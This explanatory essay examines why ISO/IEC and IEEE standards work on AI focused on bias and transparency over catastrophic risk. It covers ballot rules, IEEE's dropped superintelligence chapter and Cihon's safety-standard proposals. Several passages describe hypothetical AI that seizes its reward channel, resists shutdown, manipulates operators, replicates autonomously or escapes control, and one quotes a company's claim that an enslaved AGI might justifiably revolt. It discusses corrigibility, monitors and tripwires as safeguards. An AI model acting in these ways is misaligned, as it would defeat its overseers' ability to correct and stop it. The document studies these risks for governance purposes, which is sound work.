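# Why Engineering Standards Bodies Focused on Near-Term AI Ethics Rather Than Catastrophic Risk

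## How standards bodies choose their subjects and reach agreement

Engineering standards bodies develop technical standards through formal procedures. Two of the largest, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are federations of national bodies, which vote on behalf of their countries. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association, and the participants in its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), are individuals and companies rather than countries. Between 2016 and 2025 these bodies and their regional and national counterparts wrote a good deal about artificial intelligence, mostly about bias, transparency, privacy, accountability and how organisations manage their AI projects. They wrote very little about AI systems that could help cause mass casualties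 or escape human control.

Near-term AI ethics deals with harms that deployed AI already causes, such as a hiring tool marking down women's applications or a credit decision nobody can explain. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI contributes to mass casualties or escapes human control, through misuse or its own behaviour. Discussion of this risk centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because they are the most likely to have dangerous capabilities, such as designing pathogens or breaking into computer networks.

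Near-term ethics and catastrophic risk overlap in security and misuse. Access controls that protect customer records from theft can also protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole a frontier model could use it for far more harmful purposes than fraud. Screening users' requests can stop both a phishing campaign and an attempt to build a biological weapon. A standard can therefore reduce catastrophic risk without mentioning it, so a security clause is only weak evidence that the committee was considering such risk.

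### What counts as a standard

ISO and IEC define a standard as a document that a recognised body approves after reaching consensus, and that supplies rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi adopt this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*. Some scholars also count the output of business consortia and open-source communities. The narrow sense is more useful here because it separates standards from frontier safety frameworks, which developers write for themselves without the agreement of an outside body. In a framework, a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and this may change its conduct more than any standard does.

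Standards differ greatly in how much they require. A requirements standard contains provisions with the word "shall", and an auditor can check whether an organisation meets them. A guidance standard contains recommendations with the word "should", which a reader may decline. A technical report contains neither, because it must be purely informative under the Directives for technical work (ISO/IEC, 2026). SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence, has published all three. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements, ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk management, and ISO/IEC TR 24368 is a report on ethical and societal concerns. Counting them all together as "AI standards" will overstate how much anyone has to do.

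Committees can also publish a technical specification for subjects still under development. Like an International Standard, it may contain requirements, but it does not have to pass a vote of all national bodies.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, meaning that it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how a product must perform. ISO and IEC bar such standards from including test methods or performance limits for the organisation's products and services. A management-system standard can therefore require a developer to have a procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities, but it cannot set the test result at which the developer must stop. A committee that wanted such a limit would have to write a different type of document.

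IEEE publishes standards, recommended practices and guides. It separates normative text, which users must follow to conform, from informative text, which they need not follow. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, a committee can also issue a trial-use standard for very new technology. It lasts at most three years, while users send in comments.

### From proposal to publication in ISO and IEC

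SC 42, a subcommittee of the information technology committee ISO/IEC JTC 1, held its first meeting in April 2018. Its scope covers standardisation in the area of artificial intelligence and guidance to other committees that develop AI applications (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). This scope is broad enough to include catastrophic risk.

Until 5 October 2026, JTC 1 and its subcommittees worked under the common Directives and their own supplement to them. A single edition then replaced both, as ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026) had announced. ISO's circular on the main changes (2026) lists new deadlines and an easier route to a short ballot, but no change to the voting thresholds. The figures below should therefore hold for votes of the last few years, though not necessarily for those of the 2010s.

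When an emerging technology is too immature for a full project, an ISO/IEC committee can start with a preliminary work item. The committee opens the item by an ordinary decision, and it lapses after 24 months unless it has become a formal proposal. In April 2022, SC 42 approved a preliminary item on mitigating ethical and societal concerns, and a year later it agreed to ballot a full project under a very similar title.

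Only a national body, a committee or its secretariat, the central management of ISO or IEC, or an outside organisation with the closest grade of liaison status can formally propose a new work item. A lone researcher or a company has to persuade one of these to submit the proposal. The proposer supplies at least an outline of the document, nominates a project leader and argues for what the Directives call market relevance. Suggested arguments include likely sales of the standard, lower trade barriers and benefits to society. A proposer can therefore argue that a standard would prevent harm, but still has to persuade people who are thinking about who will buy and use it.

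The countries that participate actively in the committee then vote, normally over 12 weeks. Two conditions apply:

- Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote yes or no must approve.
- In a committee of 17 or more such countries, at least five of those that approved must also name experts to do the work.

If a proposal has enough votes but not enough experts, the proposer can ask for a further four-week ballot to find them. When only a handful of countries understand a subject, the technical management board, which oversees the committees, can let a project start with experts from fewer than five countries. That exception could matter for frontier AI, where the companies and the knowledge are concentrated in very few places.

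Management-system standards also need a written justification, which a coordinating group reviews before the ballot. SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management system in October 2019, then approved the justification study in April 2020 and the project plan in October 2020.

Once a project exists, a working group writes the text. Countries appoint its experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity. If the group wants to widen the scope, two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must agree, so a subject the proposer left out is harder to add later than to include at the start.

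The working draft becomes a committee draft, and countries usually have eight weeks to comment on it. Each national body settles its position through a mirror committee, which follows the international committee's work. The committee circulates drafts until the chair judges that the participating countries have reached consensus. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues, and it need not be unanimous. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection comes from an important enough part of the interests concerned to count as sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they can proceed if they fail. When consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote may settle it. These rules give the chair a fair amount of discretion, and a determined minority can slow a text down without a formal veto.

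The draft then goes to the enquiry ballot, a 12-week vote open to every national body, including those that take no part in the committee. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes is published directly. If it passes but needs technical changes, the committee revises it, and it normally goes to a six-week final vote with the same thresholds. A draft that fails can be revised, published as a technical specification if it wins the separate vote for one, or dropped. The project has 36 months to reach the final stage, with one possible extension of up to a year.

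### A committee of 45 countries

In a committee with 45 participating countries, for example, each country has one vote. If all of them vote yes or no on a new project, at least 30 must support it, and at least five of those supporters must name experts.

Countries that are indifferent to a new project do not stop it if they abstain, because abstentions are not counted. Negative votes without reasons are not counted either. If 15 of the 45 countries abstain, 20 of the remaining 30 votes are enough to approve the project. In the extreme case, the project goes ahead if five countries vote yes and name experts, two vote no and 38 abstain.

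The bar for a finished draft is higher. Suppose only the same 45 countries vote. Two-thirds support would again mean 30 votes, but 12 votes against would stop the draft even if the other 33 countries supported it, because negative votes can't exceed a quarter of the total, which is 11.25. If 15 outside countries also vote, the total rises to 60 and a quarter of it is 15, so stopping the draft takes 16 votes against.

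| Ballot | Countries voting yes or no | Votes in favour needed | Votes against that stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New project | all 45 | 30, with 5 naming experts | 16 |
| New project | 30 (15 abstain) | 20, with 5 naming experts | 11 |
| Draft standard | the 45 only | 34 | 12 |
| Draft standard | the 45 and 15 others | 45, at least 30 of them from the 45 | 16 |

A new project needs two votes in favour for every vote against, and a draft needs three. A committee may therefore approve a project but fail to agree on the resulting text, and the drafters know this as they write.

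### The IEEE route

To start a project in IEEE, a standards committee, often one that belongs to an IEEE technical society, submits a project authorisation request, which fixes the project's scope. IEEE SA's Standards Board approves or refuses it. Approval gives the project four years, which the board can extend. A working group then drafts the text in meetings open to anyone with an interest. Because countries don't vote on whether to start a project, one willing committee can do so with the board's consent, which is much easier than winning the support of 30 countries out of 45.

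The final ballot is harder to pass. IEEE SA forms a separate balloting group, made up of either individuals or organisations, whose members declare an interest category such as producer, user or general interest. No category may make up more than a third of the group. At least 75% of members must return a ballot, and fewer than 30% of the returned ballots may be abstentions. Of the votes that are either yes or no with comments, at least 75% must be yes.

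If 80 members of a group of 100 return ballots and ten of them abstain, at least 53 of the remaining 70 must vote yes. An ISO/IEC draft needs the same three-to-one ratio, but here the voters are people or companies.

The working group, or part of it, must answer every comment and make a reasonable attempt to resolve objections. Substantive changes and unresolved objections go back to the voters, who may change their votes. Once these rounds are complete and the draft has 75% approval, IEEE SA considers consensus reached, even if some objectors remain. Comments in later rounds must concern changed passages or unresolved objections, so here too a subject missing from the draft becomes harder to raise as the draft nears completion.

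### Why anyone follows a standard

Firms need little outside encouragement to adopt standards that make products work together, since each firm gains when others adopt them. Railway companies, for example, want a common gauge because a train built for one gauge cannot run on another. Roberts and Ziosi observe that advanced AI has produced only modest demand for such standards, because one company's model seldom has to be technically compatible with another's.

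When a standard limits harm to others, such as pollution, the firm bears the cost of compliance while other people get much of the benefit, so firms usually adopt it under pressure from law, customers or concern for their reputation. A legislature can write a standard into a statute, or attach a legal advantage to following it, as the European Union does with harmonised standards. A dominant buyer can demand certificates from its suppliers, though Roberts and Ziosi suspect that this works less well for general-purpose AI, whose customers are spread across many sectors. World Trade Organization rules push governments to use international standards in technical regulations, with broad exceptions.

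Committees wrote standards on bias, which also limit harm, so a general reluctance to write harm-limiting standards does not explain why they focused less on catastrophic risk. Any explanation has to show why committees treated the two kinds of harm differently.

### Three explanations and a rival view

Institutional incentives may explain this focus. Committee work takes money and staff time, proposers have to argue that a standard is relevant to the market, and a standard that limits harm may not be used without outside pressure. Discrimination and privacy were already covered by laws and worried customers. If this explanation is right, catastrophic risk had neither, and committees should take it up soon after a government or a large buyer asks them to, regardless of who their members are.

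Another possible explanation is who sat on the committees. People propose and draft standards on subjects they know. If those who study dangerous capabilities or loss of control stayed away, nobody would have proposed a standard on those subjects, and five countries might have struggled to find experts to work on it. A project that began when a few particular people joined, with no new law or customer demand to prompt it, would be strong evidence for this explanation.

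The consensus-procedure explanation assumes that somebody raised catastrophic risk, and that participants then removed it or softened it into something every delegation could accept, because of objections or the expectation of them. This should leave traces, such as a failed ballot, a deleted passage, or a requirement that became a recommendation between drafts. Anticipated opposition is harder to detect, because a proposal that nobody submitted leaves no trace and looks the same as a lack of interest.

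Another view, which conflicts with all three, is that catastrophic risk was not ready to be standardised and that it was reasonable to leave it to other institutions. Roberts and Ziosi argue more generally that traditional standards bodies should handle well-established, "trailing-edge" problems and partner with newer, more agile institutions on leading-edge technical questions. They reached that position through a case study of fairness in large language models, so applying it to catastrophic risk extends it beyond the case they studied. The rules of standards bodies also provide for preliminary work items, technical specifications and trial-use standards on subjects that are still unsettled, so a defender of the view has to show that catastrophic risk was too immature even for those.

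More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The five-country rule, for instance, is procedural, but it has an effect only when the membership is small. The most helpful way to tell the explanations apart is to look at whether the subject dropped out before anyone proposed it, in a ballot, during drafting, or through a deliberate decision to wait.

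## IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design and its missing superintelligence chapter

IEEE took up catastrophic risk early, in a draft guide to AI ethics called *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in December 2016. One chapter covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can handle roughly the range of tasks people can, and superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses people. The second draft, a year later, included an updated version of the chapter, but the finished First Edition of 2019 left it out. The omission can't be explained by a lack of people proposing the subject, since someone had already proposed it and written the chapter.

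### A guide, not a standard

The guide came from the IEEE Global Initiative, a programme on the ethics of AI and autonomous systems that began in April 2016. IEEE wanted it to move beyond both "the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" around these technologies, and to show that attention to ethical values would help innovation and reduce fear. John Havens, the executive director, described the mandate in more practical terms in *Ethically Aligned Standards* (2017), as a guide for technologists who face pressing ethical questions.

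Superintelligence did not fit either account very well. A chapter on machines that might resist shutdown was unlikely to reduce fear, and in 2016 the problem was less pressing than biased credit models. The initiative still gave it one of its eight committees.

More than a hundred contributors finished version 1 of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* in about eight months. Alan Winfield, who co-chaired the committee on general principles, recalled in Robohub's article *Ethically aligned design* that the timetable was very demanding and most meetings took place by phone.

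They could move so fast partly because no version of *Ethically Aligned Design* was a standard. IEEE produced it through Industry Connections, a programme in which people discuss new technology before any standards project begins. IEEE's *Executive Summary* of version 2 says in capital letters that the document is not an IEEE standard, and also says that it is neither a code of conduct nor an IEEE position. Its recommendations were only "candidate" recommendations. Each chapter reflected the views of the people who wrote it, and IEEE warned that even a committee's listed members might not have reached final agreement on the text. The presence of a superintelligence chapter in the drafts is therefore weak evidence that IEEE's wider membership agreed with it.

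Ethically Aligned Design could still influence standards, because IEEE expected to submit parts of it to the formal process. By December 2017, the initiative behind it had inspired eleven standards projects, which began the IEEE 7000 series and covered subjects such as transparency, privacy and bias. None was about AGI, though one, on fail-safe design, covered a related subject.

### The argument of the 2016 chapter

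The superintelligence committee's chapter fills seven pages of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute chaired the committee. Both institutes are non-profits concerned with extreme risks from AI. The chapter opens with the possibility that future AI will change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The committee thought this could bring unprecedented prosperity, but only if the AI community made a concerted effort to steer it that way.

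The technical argument starts from the objective function, the mathematical statement of what a system should maximise, which designers can specify wrongly or too loosely. In a weak system with a narrow job, the mistake does limited damage. A more capable system pursues more complex objectives, in more areas and with less supervision, so the same small mistake can have very large effects. Unintended behaviour therefore becomes more dangerous as capability grows, even if designers make no more mistakes.

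The committee drew on two literatures for examples of how this could go wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, described failures that machine-learning researchers could already study. A system might seize control of the channel that delivers its reward, misbehave when conditions differ from those in training, or try dangerous actions while it is still learning. Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more abstractly that a system with almost any goal has reason to pursue "convergent instrumental subgoals", such as gathering resources and keeping itself running, because these help it reach that goal. The committee also cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and a 2008 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A sceptic who rejected the instrumental-goals argument as speculation about machines nobody had built would still have to deal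 with the problems Amodei and colleagues described.

The committee's second technical point was that safety may be hard to add later. It compared AI with the programming language C, whose designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a null character instead of storing its length at the start. This saved memory and made code elegant, but it also left C programs open to buffer overflow attacks, in which an attacker supplies more data than the program has reserved memory for. Decades later, these attacks were still among the most common and damaging. The committee thought that a team might likewise choose a method for building advanced AI because it was efficient, and discover too late that the system was very hard to align with its operators' interests.

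This point weakens the case for waiting to set standards until a technology has matured, because early design choices may be hard to reverse by then. But the C example works only because we now know that null-terminated strings were the wrong choice. In 2016 nobody could say with much confidence which AI methods would turn out to be similar mistakes, and a standard that picked the wrong method could have locked it in.

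### What the committee recommended

The committee asked research teams to make their systems *corrigible*, a term it took from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible system helps its operators shut it down or modify it, or at least does not resist. An off switch alone doesn't make a system corrigible because, according to the instrumental-goals argument, a capable system may have a reason to stop people from reaching the switch.

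"Safe by design" had a similarly strict meaning. If everything goes to plan, the system should not need its external restraints. As an example, the committee said a system is not safe by design if it has strong incentives to manipulate its operators but can't because its designers have limited its actions. Developers should still use sealed test environments, monitors and tripwires in case the design fails.

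Other recommendations concerned organisations. A developer of very capable systems should set up a review board of impartial experts, who would follow each project from its start. The board and the team should agree in advance which events trigger a special review, and the committee suggested three:

- the system dramatically outperforms expectations
- it improves itself rapidly
- it fails to be corrigible

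The committee said Google DeepMind and Lucid AI already had review boards. It wanted researchers to share safety work openly and to be able to report a lab that fell behind on safety without fear of retribution. It was more cautious about sharing other research results openly.

Some of the committee's recommendations could have gone into a standard fairly easily. A management-system standard could require a review board, a list of trigger events and a channel for reporting concerns, and an auditor could check that they existed. Corrigibility and safety by design would have been much harder to standardize, because the committee offered no test for either. Advice to cultivate a "safety mindset" could hardly become a requirement.

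The committee wanted common standards or best practices for the review boards, but suggested they might come from groups like the Partnership on AI, which leading AI companies had founded a few months earlier. It did not suggest IEEE, even though it was writing in an IEEE document and the initiative existed partly to propose IEEE standards. Bourgon, Mallah and their colleagues gave no reason, though perhaps they thought an industry group would move faster or have more influence over the labs. At least in this text, the people at IEEE who knew most about the subject were not pressing IEEE to standardise it.

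The chapter also covers only part of catastrophic risk. It is mainly about systems that behave in ways nobody intended, and has little on people using AI to kill on a large scale. The chapter on autonomous weapons came closer, with warnings about proliferation, untraceable attacks and conflicts that escalate too fast for people to intervene.

### A more guarded version 2

The initiative grew from about 100 people to more than 250 in 2017, and version 2 had thirteen sections, up from eight. Bourgon and Mallah still chaired the superintelligence committee, and Mallah also sat on the initiative's executive committee.

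In the overview of version 2, IEEE placed the subject under "Future Technology Concerns" with the heading "Safety and Beneficence of Alleged Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". The word "Alleged" was new. In 2016, the committee had stated in its own voice that unintended behaviour grows more dangerous as capability increases. Version 2 qualified this claim with "according to some theories".

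The editors seem to have been wary of grand vocabulary in general, so the word "alleged" in the committee's name may not mean that anyone at IEEE had lost patience with the subject. The same overview refers to the "alleged potential" of machines for autonomy, and the initiative had decided that year to avoid the term "artificial intelligence" where it could. The list of chairs a few pages later gives the committee's name without "alleged", so an editor may have added it.

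In other ways the new summary was blunter than the 2016 one, which had opened with prosperity. It named misuse as well as poor design as a source of considerable risk. It also warned that dangerous behaviour would become difficult to correct, and that some AGI designs probably could not be aligned with human interests.

### Comments from the public

IEEE asked for public comments on both drafts. One of the plainest objections to version 1 came from Artificial General Intelligence Inc., which posted its response online on 12 January 2017. It is unclear whether the company also sent the response to IEEE.

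The company's main complaint was that nobody had shown AGI to be close, and that IEEE was spreading fear about a danger that might not exist. This doesn't fully answer the committee's argument, which gave no date for AGI and depended on early design choices being hard to undo. The company's better point was that IEEE had failed to separate research from products. It argued that a driverless car puts lives at risk and needs ethical scrutiny, while academic research on AGI does not, and that rules written for products would slow that research. The committee did want to oversee research, since its review boards would start work at the beginning of a project. Its implicit answer was that a sufficiently capable system could be dangerous before anyone sold it.

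Artificial General Intelligence Inc. also argued that IEEE's approach would enslave any true AGI, which might then justifiably revolt. It warned that a system smarter than people could escape human control. Bourgon and Mallah's committee had much the same worry, but it wanted machines with no motive to resist, whereas the company wanted to give such machines legal rights.

IEEE received more than 200 pages of comments on version 1 and conceded that it had not addressed all of them directly, though it had intended to. When it described the changes it had made in response, it singled out two complaints, neither of them about superintelligence. One was that key terms were inconsistent, and the other was that the document was too Western.

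IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* reproduces the comments on version 2 as received. One commenter, Nathan Obrien, took superintelligence seriously and borrowed Bostrom's example of a machine with the goal of making people smile. The machine tells jokes at first, but once it is capable enough, it switches to fixing people's faces in a permanent smile because that works better. Obrien also cited a real game-playing program that learned to pause Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose. He wanted IEEE to replace human well-being in the guide's title with "good and aligned" AI.

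Others favored more familiar problems, without criticizing the superintelligence chapter itself. Karen Rivoire, a human-resources executive, told IEEE that fear-mongering does not work and asked it to stop using images of robots taking over. Emil Vlad, an engineer, wanted the initiative to build on decades of safety practice in automation. He also doubted people would ever understand the most advanced systems, since one reason to build them is to solve problems too complex for people. If he was right, those systems would struggle to meet the committee's 2016 recommendation that operators be able to follow a system's reasoning.

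ARTICLE 19, a free-expression campaign group, thought the goals of the initiative's committees sometimes contradicted each other. It asked IEEE for notice if the document was ever going to become an official guideline. Critics could tolerate a loose collection of drafts but would probably have examined a text with IEEE's authority much more closely.

### The First Edition without the chapter

The First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, omitted chapters on superintelligence, autonomous weapons, and extended reality (which includes virtual and augmented reality) "for timing reasons", according to its acknowledgements. Three committees were still working on the chapters, which could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication once they had completed review and IEEE had accepted them. It is unclear whether a finished superintelligence chapter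 was ever published.

The overview of version 2 listed four subjects as future technology concerns. Only one of them, affective computing (systems that detect or imitate emotion), made it into the First Edition. All the other subjects in version 2 survived in some form. The finished guide therefore lost most of its material on technology that was still some way off, as well as the two chapters that dealt most with mass casualties and loss of control.

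The remaining text was very general. One of the First Edition's eight principles is that creators "shall guard against all potential misuses and risks" of their systems. Although it is worded as a requirement, nobody can audit a developer against something so broad. Unlike the 2016 chapter, the principle does not name a dangerous behaviour to look for or an event that should prompt a review.

### Why the chapter was missing

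IEEE attributed the missing superintelligence chapter to delay, and the circumstances mostly fit that explanation. Two drafts were already public, but IEEE had not yet accepted the chapter. The acknowledgements therefore also support a more specific version of this explanation, that the chapter was stuck in review. They contain no sign that a reviewer had objected to it.

IEEE's plans for the final edition may explain why review took longer than drafting. After version 2, IEEE planned to have committees vote, under IEEE SA's consensus procedures, on which candidate recommendations should become full recommendations. The drafts had faced no such vote. A chapter on a disputed subject could easily take longer to pass and miss the deadline without anybody rejecting it. This explanation is plausible but conjectural, since IEEE did not say how far the chapter had got or what was holding it up.

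Some circumstantial evidence supports the idea that IEEE dropped the chapter because it was controversial. The wording had become more guarded, at least one company had objected loudly, and the initiative had set out to reduce fear. The chapter on autonomous weapons, also a contentious subject, disappeared at the same time. But so did the chapter on extended reality, and it is hard to see why that would have been controversial. "Timing reasons" may have been a polite excuse for dropping the first two chapters and the real reason for dropping the third, though nothing in the acknowledgements suggests this. IEEE had also published the superintelligence section in version 2, after its general counsel reviewed the whole document.

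Loss of interest is the least likely explanation for the chapter's omission in 2019. IEEE described the committee's work as ongoing, Bourgon and Mallah were still its chairs, and Mallah was still on the executive committee. Interest may have faded later, which would matter if the chapter never appeared, but that would not explain why it was left out in 2019.

This case is evidence against the view that standards bodies neglected catastrophic risk because they lacked specialists in it. Specialists joined the initiative early, ran their own committee and were represented in its leadership. Consensus procedure is a more plausible explanation, because the chapter appeared when the requirements for inclusion were loose and was absent once IEEE's acceptance was needed, though no failed vote or deleted passage proves this. Institutional incentives may have played a part earlier. The initiative's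 members repeatedly proposed standards projects, but by the end of 2017 none of the approved projects was about AGI, and the superintelligence committee had looked to the Partnership on AI for common rules.

### "Safety-first" in Global Initiative 2.0

IEEE SA has since relaunched the programme as Global Initiative 2.0 and describes its approach as "safety-first". Contributors to *Ethically Aligned Design* had already used "safety" in two quite different senses, so the phrase may not mean a return to the subject of the missing chapter.

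In his comments on version 2, Vlad used "safety" as most engineers do, to mean preventing accidents. He pointed out that some systems, such as an aircraft's flight management system, are dangerous if they stop, so a safe design has to keep them running in a reduced mode. For Bourgon and Mallah's committee, a safe system was above all one that let its operators stop it and had no incentive to work against them. A programme can put safety first in Vlad's sense, with better testing and fewer failures in deployed products, without addressing the committee's problem, so a slogan about putting safety first does not by itself commit IEEE to working on corrigibility or loss of control.

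## Early proposals to use standards against catastrophic AI risk

In 2019, the year IEEE published its guide without the superintelligence chapter, Oxford researcher Peter Cihon urged people worried about extreme AI risk to take standards bodies seriously. In *Standards for AI Governance*, he feared that countries competing for AI companies would neglect oversight, which could lead to harms ranging from biased systems to threats to human survival. He argued that designing a new institution would take time, whereas ISO and IEEE already knew how to get experts to agree.

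Cihon doubted that the standards bodies' current work would be enough. SC 42 was mostly trying to make markets more efficient, IEEE was mostly addressing ethical concerns, and both might overlook safety in fundamental research. The laboratories that shared his worries were largely absent from the committees.

### How a voluntary standard could change a laboratory

Cihon's best evidence that firms will pay to limit harm was ISO 14001, a standard for managing an organisation's effect on the environment. By 2017 it had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although getting one could cost over $100,000 per facility. Firms paid partly because a certificate improved their reputation with environmental regulators. But the standard mainly spread good practice to middle-tier firms and did not solve the larger environmental problems. He expected AI standards to be useful but incomplete in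 the same way.

If one large market makes a standard compulsory, a multinational may follow it everywhere to simplify administration, then lobby other countries to impose it on competitors. DuPont did something like this when it pushed for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States regulated them. Since multinationals do much of the leading AI research, Cihon thought one country's law could spread the same way.

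He also hoped standards would help rival developers trust each other. Complete openness can be dangerous because publishing an advanced system could help someone misuse it. By publicly committing to a safety standard, a lab can tell its rivals something about its practices without releasing the system. That might make the rivals less inclined to cut corners, but only if they believe the commitment, so someone has to check that the lab is following the standard.

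Cihon acknowledged that the argument was weakest for fundamental research. Outside pressure to adopt a standard weakens as an activity gets further from a sale, because customers can insist on certified products but don't buy training experiments. World Trade Organization rules don't help much, since they cover only products and related processes. He concluded that a safety standard for basic research was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by the AI community. If he was right, committees could neglect catastrophic risk even if none of their members opposed addressing it.

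Mueller (2026) still calls voluntary consensus standards the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI when ideal governance is out of reach, citing their success with earlier digital technologies. Much of that success came from the need for compatible products, so it is weak evidence that standards can address catastrophic risk.

### Two prototype standards

Cihon sketched two standards that he thought would help, one of which was a safety process standard. Its simplest form was a checklist that researchers would fill in before starting work, recording a precise specification of the system, the steps they had taken to make it robust, and how they would check and control its behaviour (assurance).

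A more ambitious version would have one standard to define high-risk projects, another to set precautions for each level of risk, and others to cover certification and monitoring. Monitoring might include tracking researchers' use of large amounts of computing hardware in real time.

His other prototype was a standard for measuring AI capabilities consistently around the world. Developers could use the results to decide which systems needed stronger precautions, and governments could refer to them in a treaty. ISO's methods for measuring greenhouse gas emissions support the Paris climate agreement in a similar way. AI researchers had nothing close to this in 2019. Cihon singled out the GLUE benchmark as promising, but it only combined nine tests of language understanding. He accepted that a general capability standard would have to wait for more fundamental research.

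The checklist would have been much easier to standardise than corrigibility, which the superintelligence committee had recommended to IEEE, because an auditor can see whether a team has filled in a form. But it was also much weaker, because a team could complete every line and still build something dangerous, and an auditor without a measure of capability would struggle to detect the danger. The view that catastrophic risk was too immature to standardise was therefore partly justified in 2019, but it applied better to measuring dangerous capabilities than to requiring researchers to document their precautions.

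Two months after the report, the checklist appeared in a submission to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that was planning federal work on AI standards. The submission came from the Center for the Governance of AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019), along with two scholars from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They told NIST that it would underestimate the need for safety standards if it relied on what companies asked for. They wanted the government to fund safety research and to signal that future procurement contracts would require the standards.

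They also wanted safety standards to cover research and development. Existing work concentrated on fail-safe design, an idea from industries such as aviation, but they thought AI could create new dangers well before a product reached the market. The critics of IEEE's first draft, by contrast, had wanted to keep research and products apart to protect research from rules.

This submission says little about catastrophic risk. It warns that increasingly capable systems "could pose serious risks" and cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but it does not explicitly mention mass casualties or loss of control. The safety process standard is one of its five ideas, and two of the others are about explaining a model's behaviour. The organisations had toned the subject down before any standards committee could object to it, perhaps because they expected officials to dismiss more dramatic language or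 because such language didn't fit NIST's questions about trade and procurement.

### Who joined the committees

Cihon wanted leading labs to have staff who understood standards, and AI researchers to join the committees. The American mirror committee for SC 42 was open to any US national materially affected by its work, for a fee of several hundred to several thousand dollars a year. Joining an IEEE working group was simpler. He recommended IEEE's projects on transparency and fail-safe design, where newcomers could help make sure their scope covered long-term risks.

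He nevertheless considered SC 42 the better long-term investment. Governments cited ISO standards in regulation, and he found no such mandates for IEEE standards. An industry group such as the Partnership on AI could become a liaison organisation to SC 42, which would let it nominate experts and propose standards, but not vote.

Few of the leading AI organisations had taken up these opportunities by 2019. Cihon found only Google and Microsoft on the American mirror committee and none on the British one. He also reported that IEEE's working groups on AI ethics had very few volunteers from such organisations, although he based this only on observing one group and interviewing the chair of another.

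These findings are about companies, whose delegates may know nothing about catastrophic risk. Safety researchers could also have joined through a university or as individuals. Measuring how far they neglected standards would require a count of those on committees before 2023, which Cihon does not provide. Bourgon and Mallah had engaged with IEEE, but their committee was writing a chapter for a guide, not drafting a standard.

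Researchers and organizations had understandable reasons to stay away from formal standards work. A researcher may set an informal standard by releasing a popular benchmark or software library in the course of ordinary research, while committee work takes additional time. According to Cihon, some people also worried that public engagement could undermine policy efforts on AI safety. OpenAI's charter mentioned sharing research on standards, but in a later period when the company would publish less of its other work. The Partnership on AI was developing best practices instead of formal standards.

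Cihon also made his case on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, many of whom worry about extreme risks from AI. In his post, *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, he assumed that most readers had hardly thought about international standards and conceded that the work was "notoriously dull".

One reader asked for an example of an international standard that had prevented a lot of harm relative to its cost to companies, and couldn't think of one for consumer products. Someone who had worked on energy-efficiency standards replied that national standards sometimes spread abroad, as the US Energy Star programme had. This only partly answered the question, since a standard can spread widely without preventing much harm.

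At least one safety organisation took up standards work after 2019. SaferAI, a French non-profit that models the risks of AI, has a standardisation lead, James Gealy, who has roles in several standards efforts and is the guest in Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*. His job is close to what Cihon had asked the labs to create, though one example does not show how common such posts are.

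Standards bodies gave catastrophic risk little attention, and most of the AI labs closest to the problem sent nobody to change that. The evidence that independent safety researchers also neglected standards bodies is much weaker.

### Can a standard get ahead of practice?

Better attendance might not have been enough. Committees usually write down what the best firms already do so that others can copy it, which is roughly how ISO 14001 helped middle-tier companies. A frontier lab has nobody to copy, so if a new danger appears in its models first, a committee that wants to protect the public has to recommend precautions that may never have been tried.

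Such a standard might also burden mainly the careful labs. A responsible lab could spend months satisfying clauses that do nothing for the hardest safety problems, while a reckless competitor ignored them and pulled ahead. This is a good argument against relying on a voluntary standard alone. It is less persuasive if a government enforces the standard, or if weaker labs reach dangerous capabilities a year or two after the leaders and can adopt precautions the leaders have already tested.

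Standards might also help indirectly. Cihon suggested that standards for security and explainability could draw funding away from opaque and unsafe methods. A standard could also restrict an AI agent's access to the internet. The benefits would be modest, but a committee could write such standards without knowing how to give an AI safe goals or control a superintelligence.

Safety researchers could also develop a practice elsewhere and bring it to ISO later. The C programming language came from Bell Laboratories and the PDF format from Adobe, and both became ISO standards. Cihon pointed out that JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, lets approved outside organisations submit finished specifications for national bodies to vote on. More than a hundred standards had taken this route by 2019.

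A more radical option is a separate standards body for AI safety, made up of people who already take loss of control seriously. It could start work without first persuading two-thirds of the countries voting in SC 42, but it would lack ISO's place in trade rules and national regulation, which was much of the reason to use a standards body. Cihon thought a specialised treaty organisation, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, might suit AI research well, but left its design to others.

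By 2023, some people concerned about frontier AI were using "standard" in a different sense. *Safety standards*, an online essay from May of that year, defined a standard as a policy, agreed to by a lab or required by law, with a triggering condition and a set of obligations. In the essay's example, a lab whose system can replicate autonomously must spend at least 5% of the training cost on a month of information-security audits before deployment.

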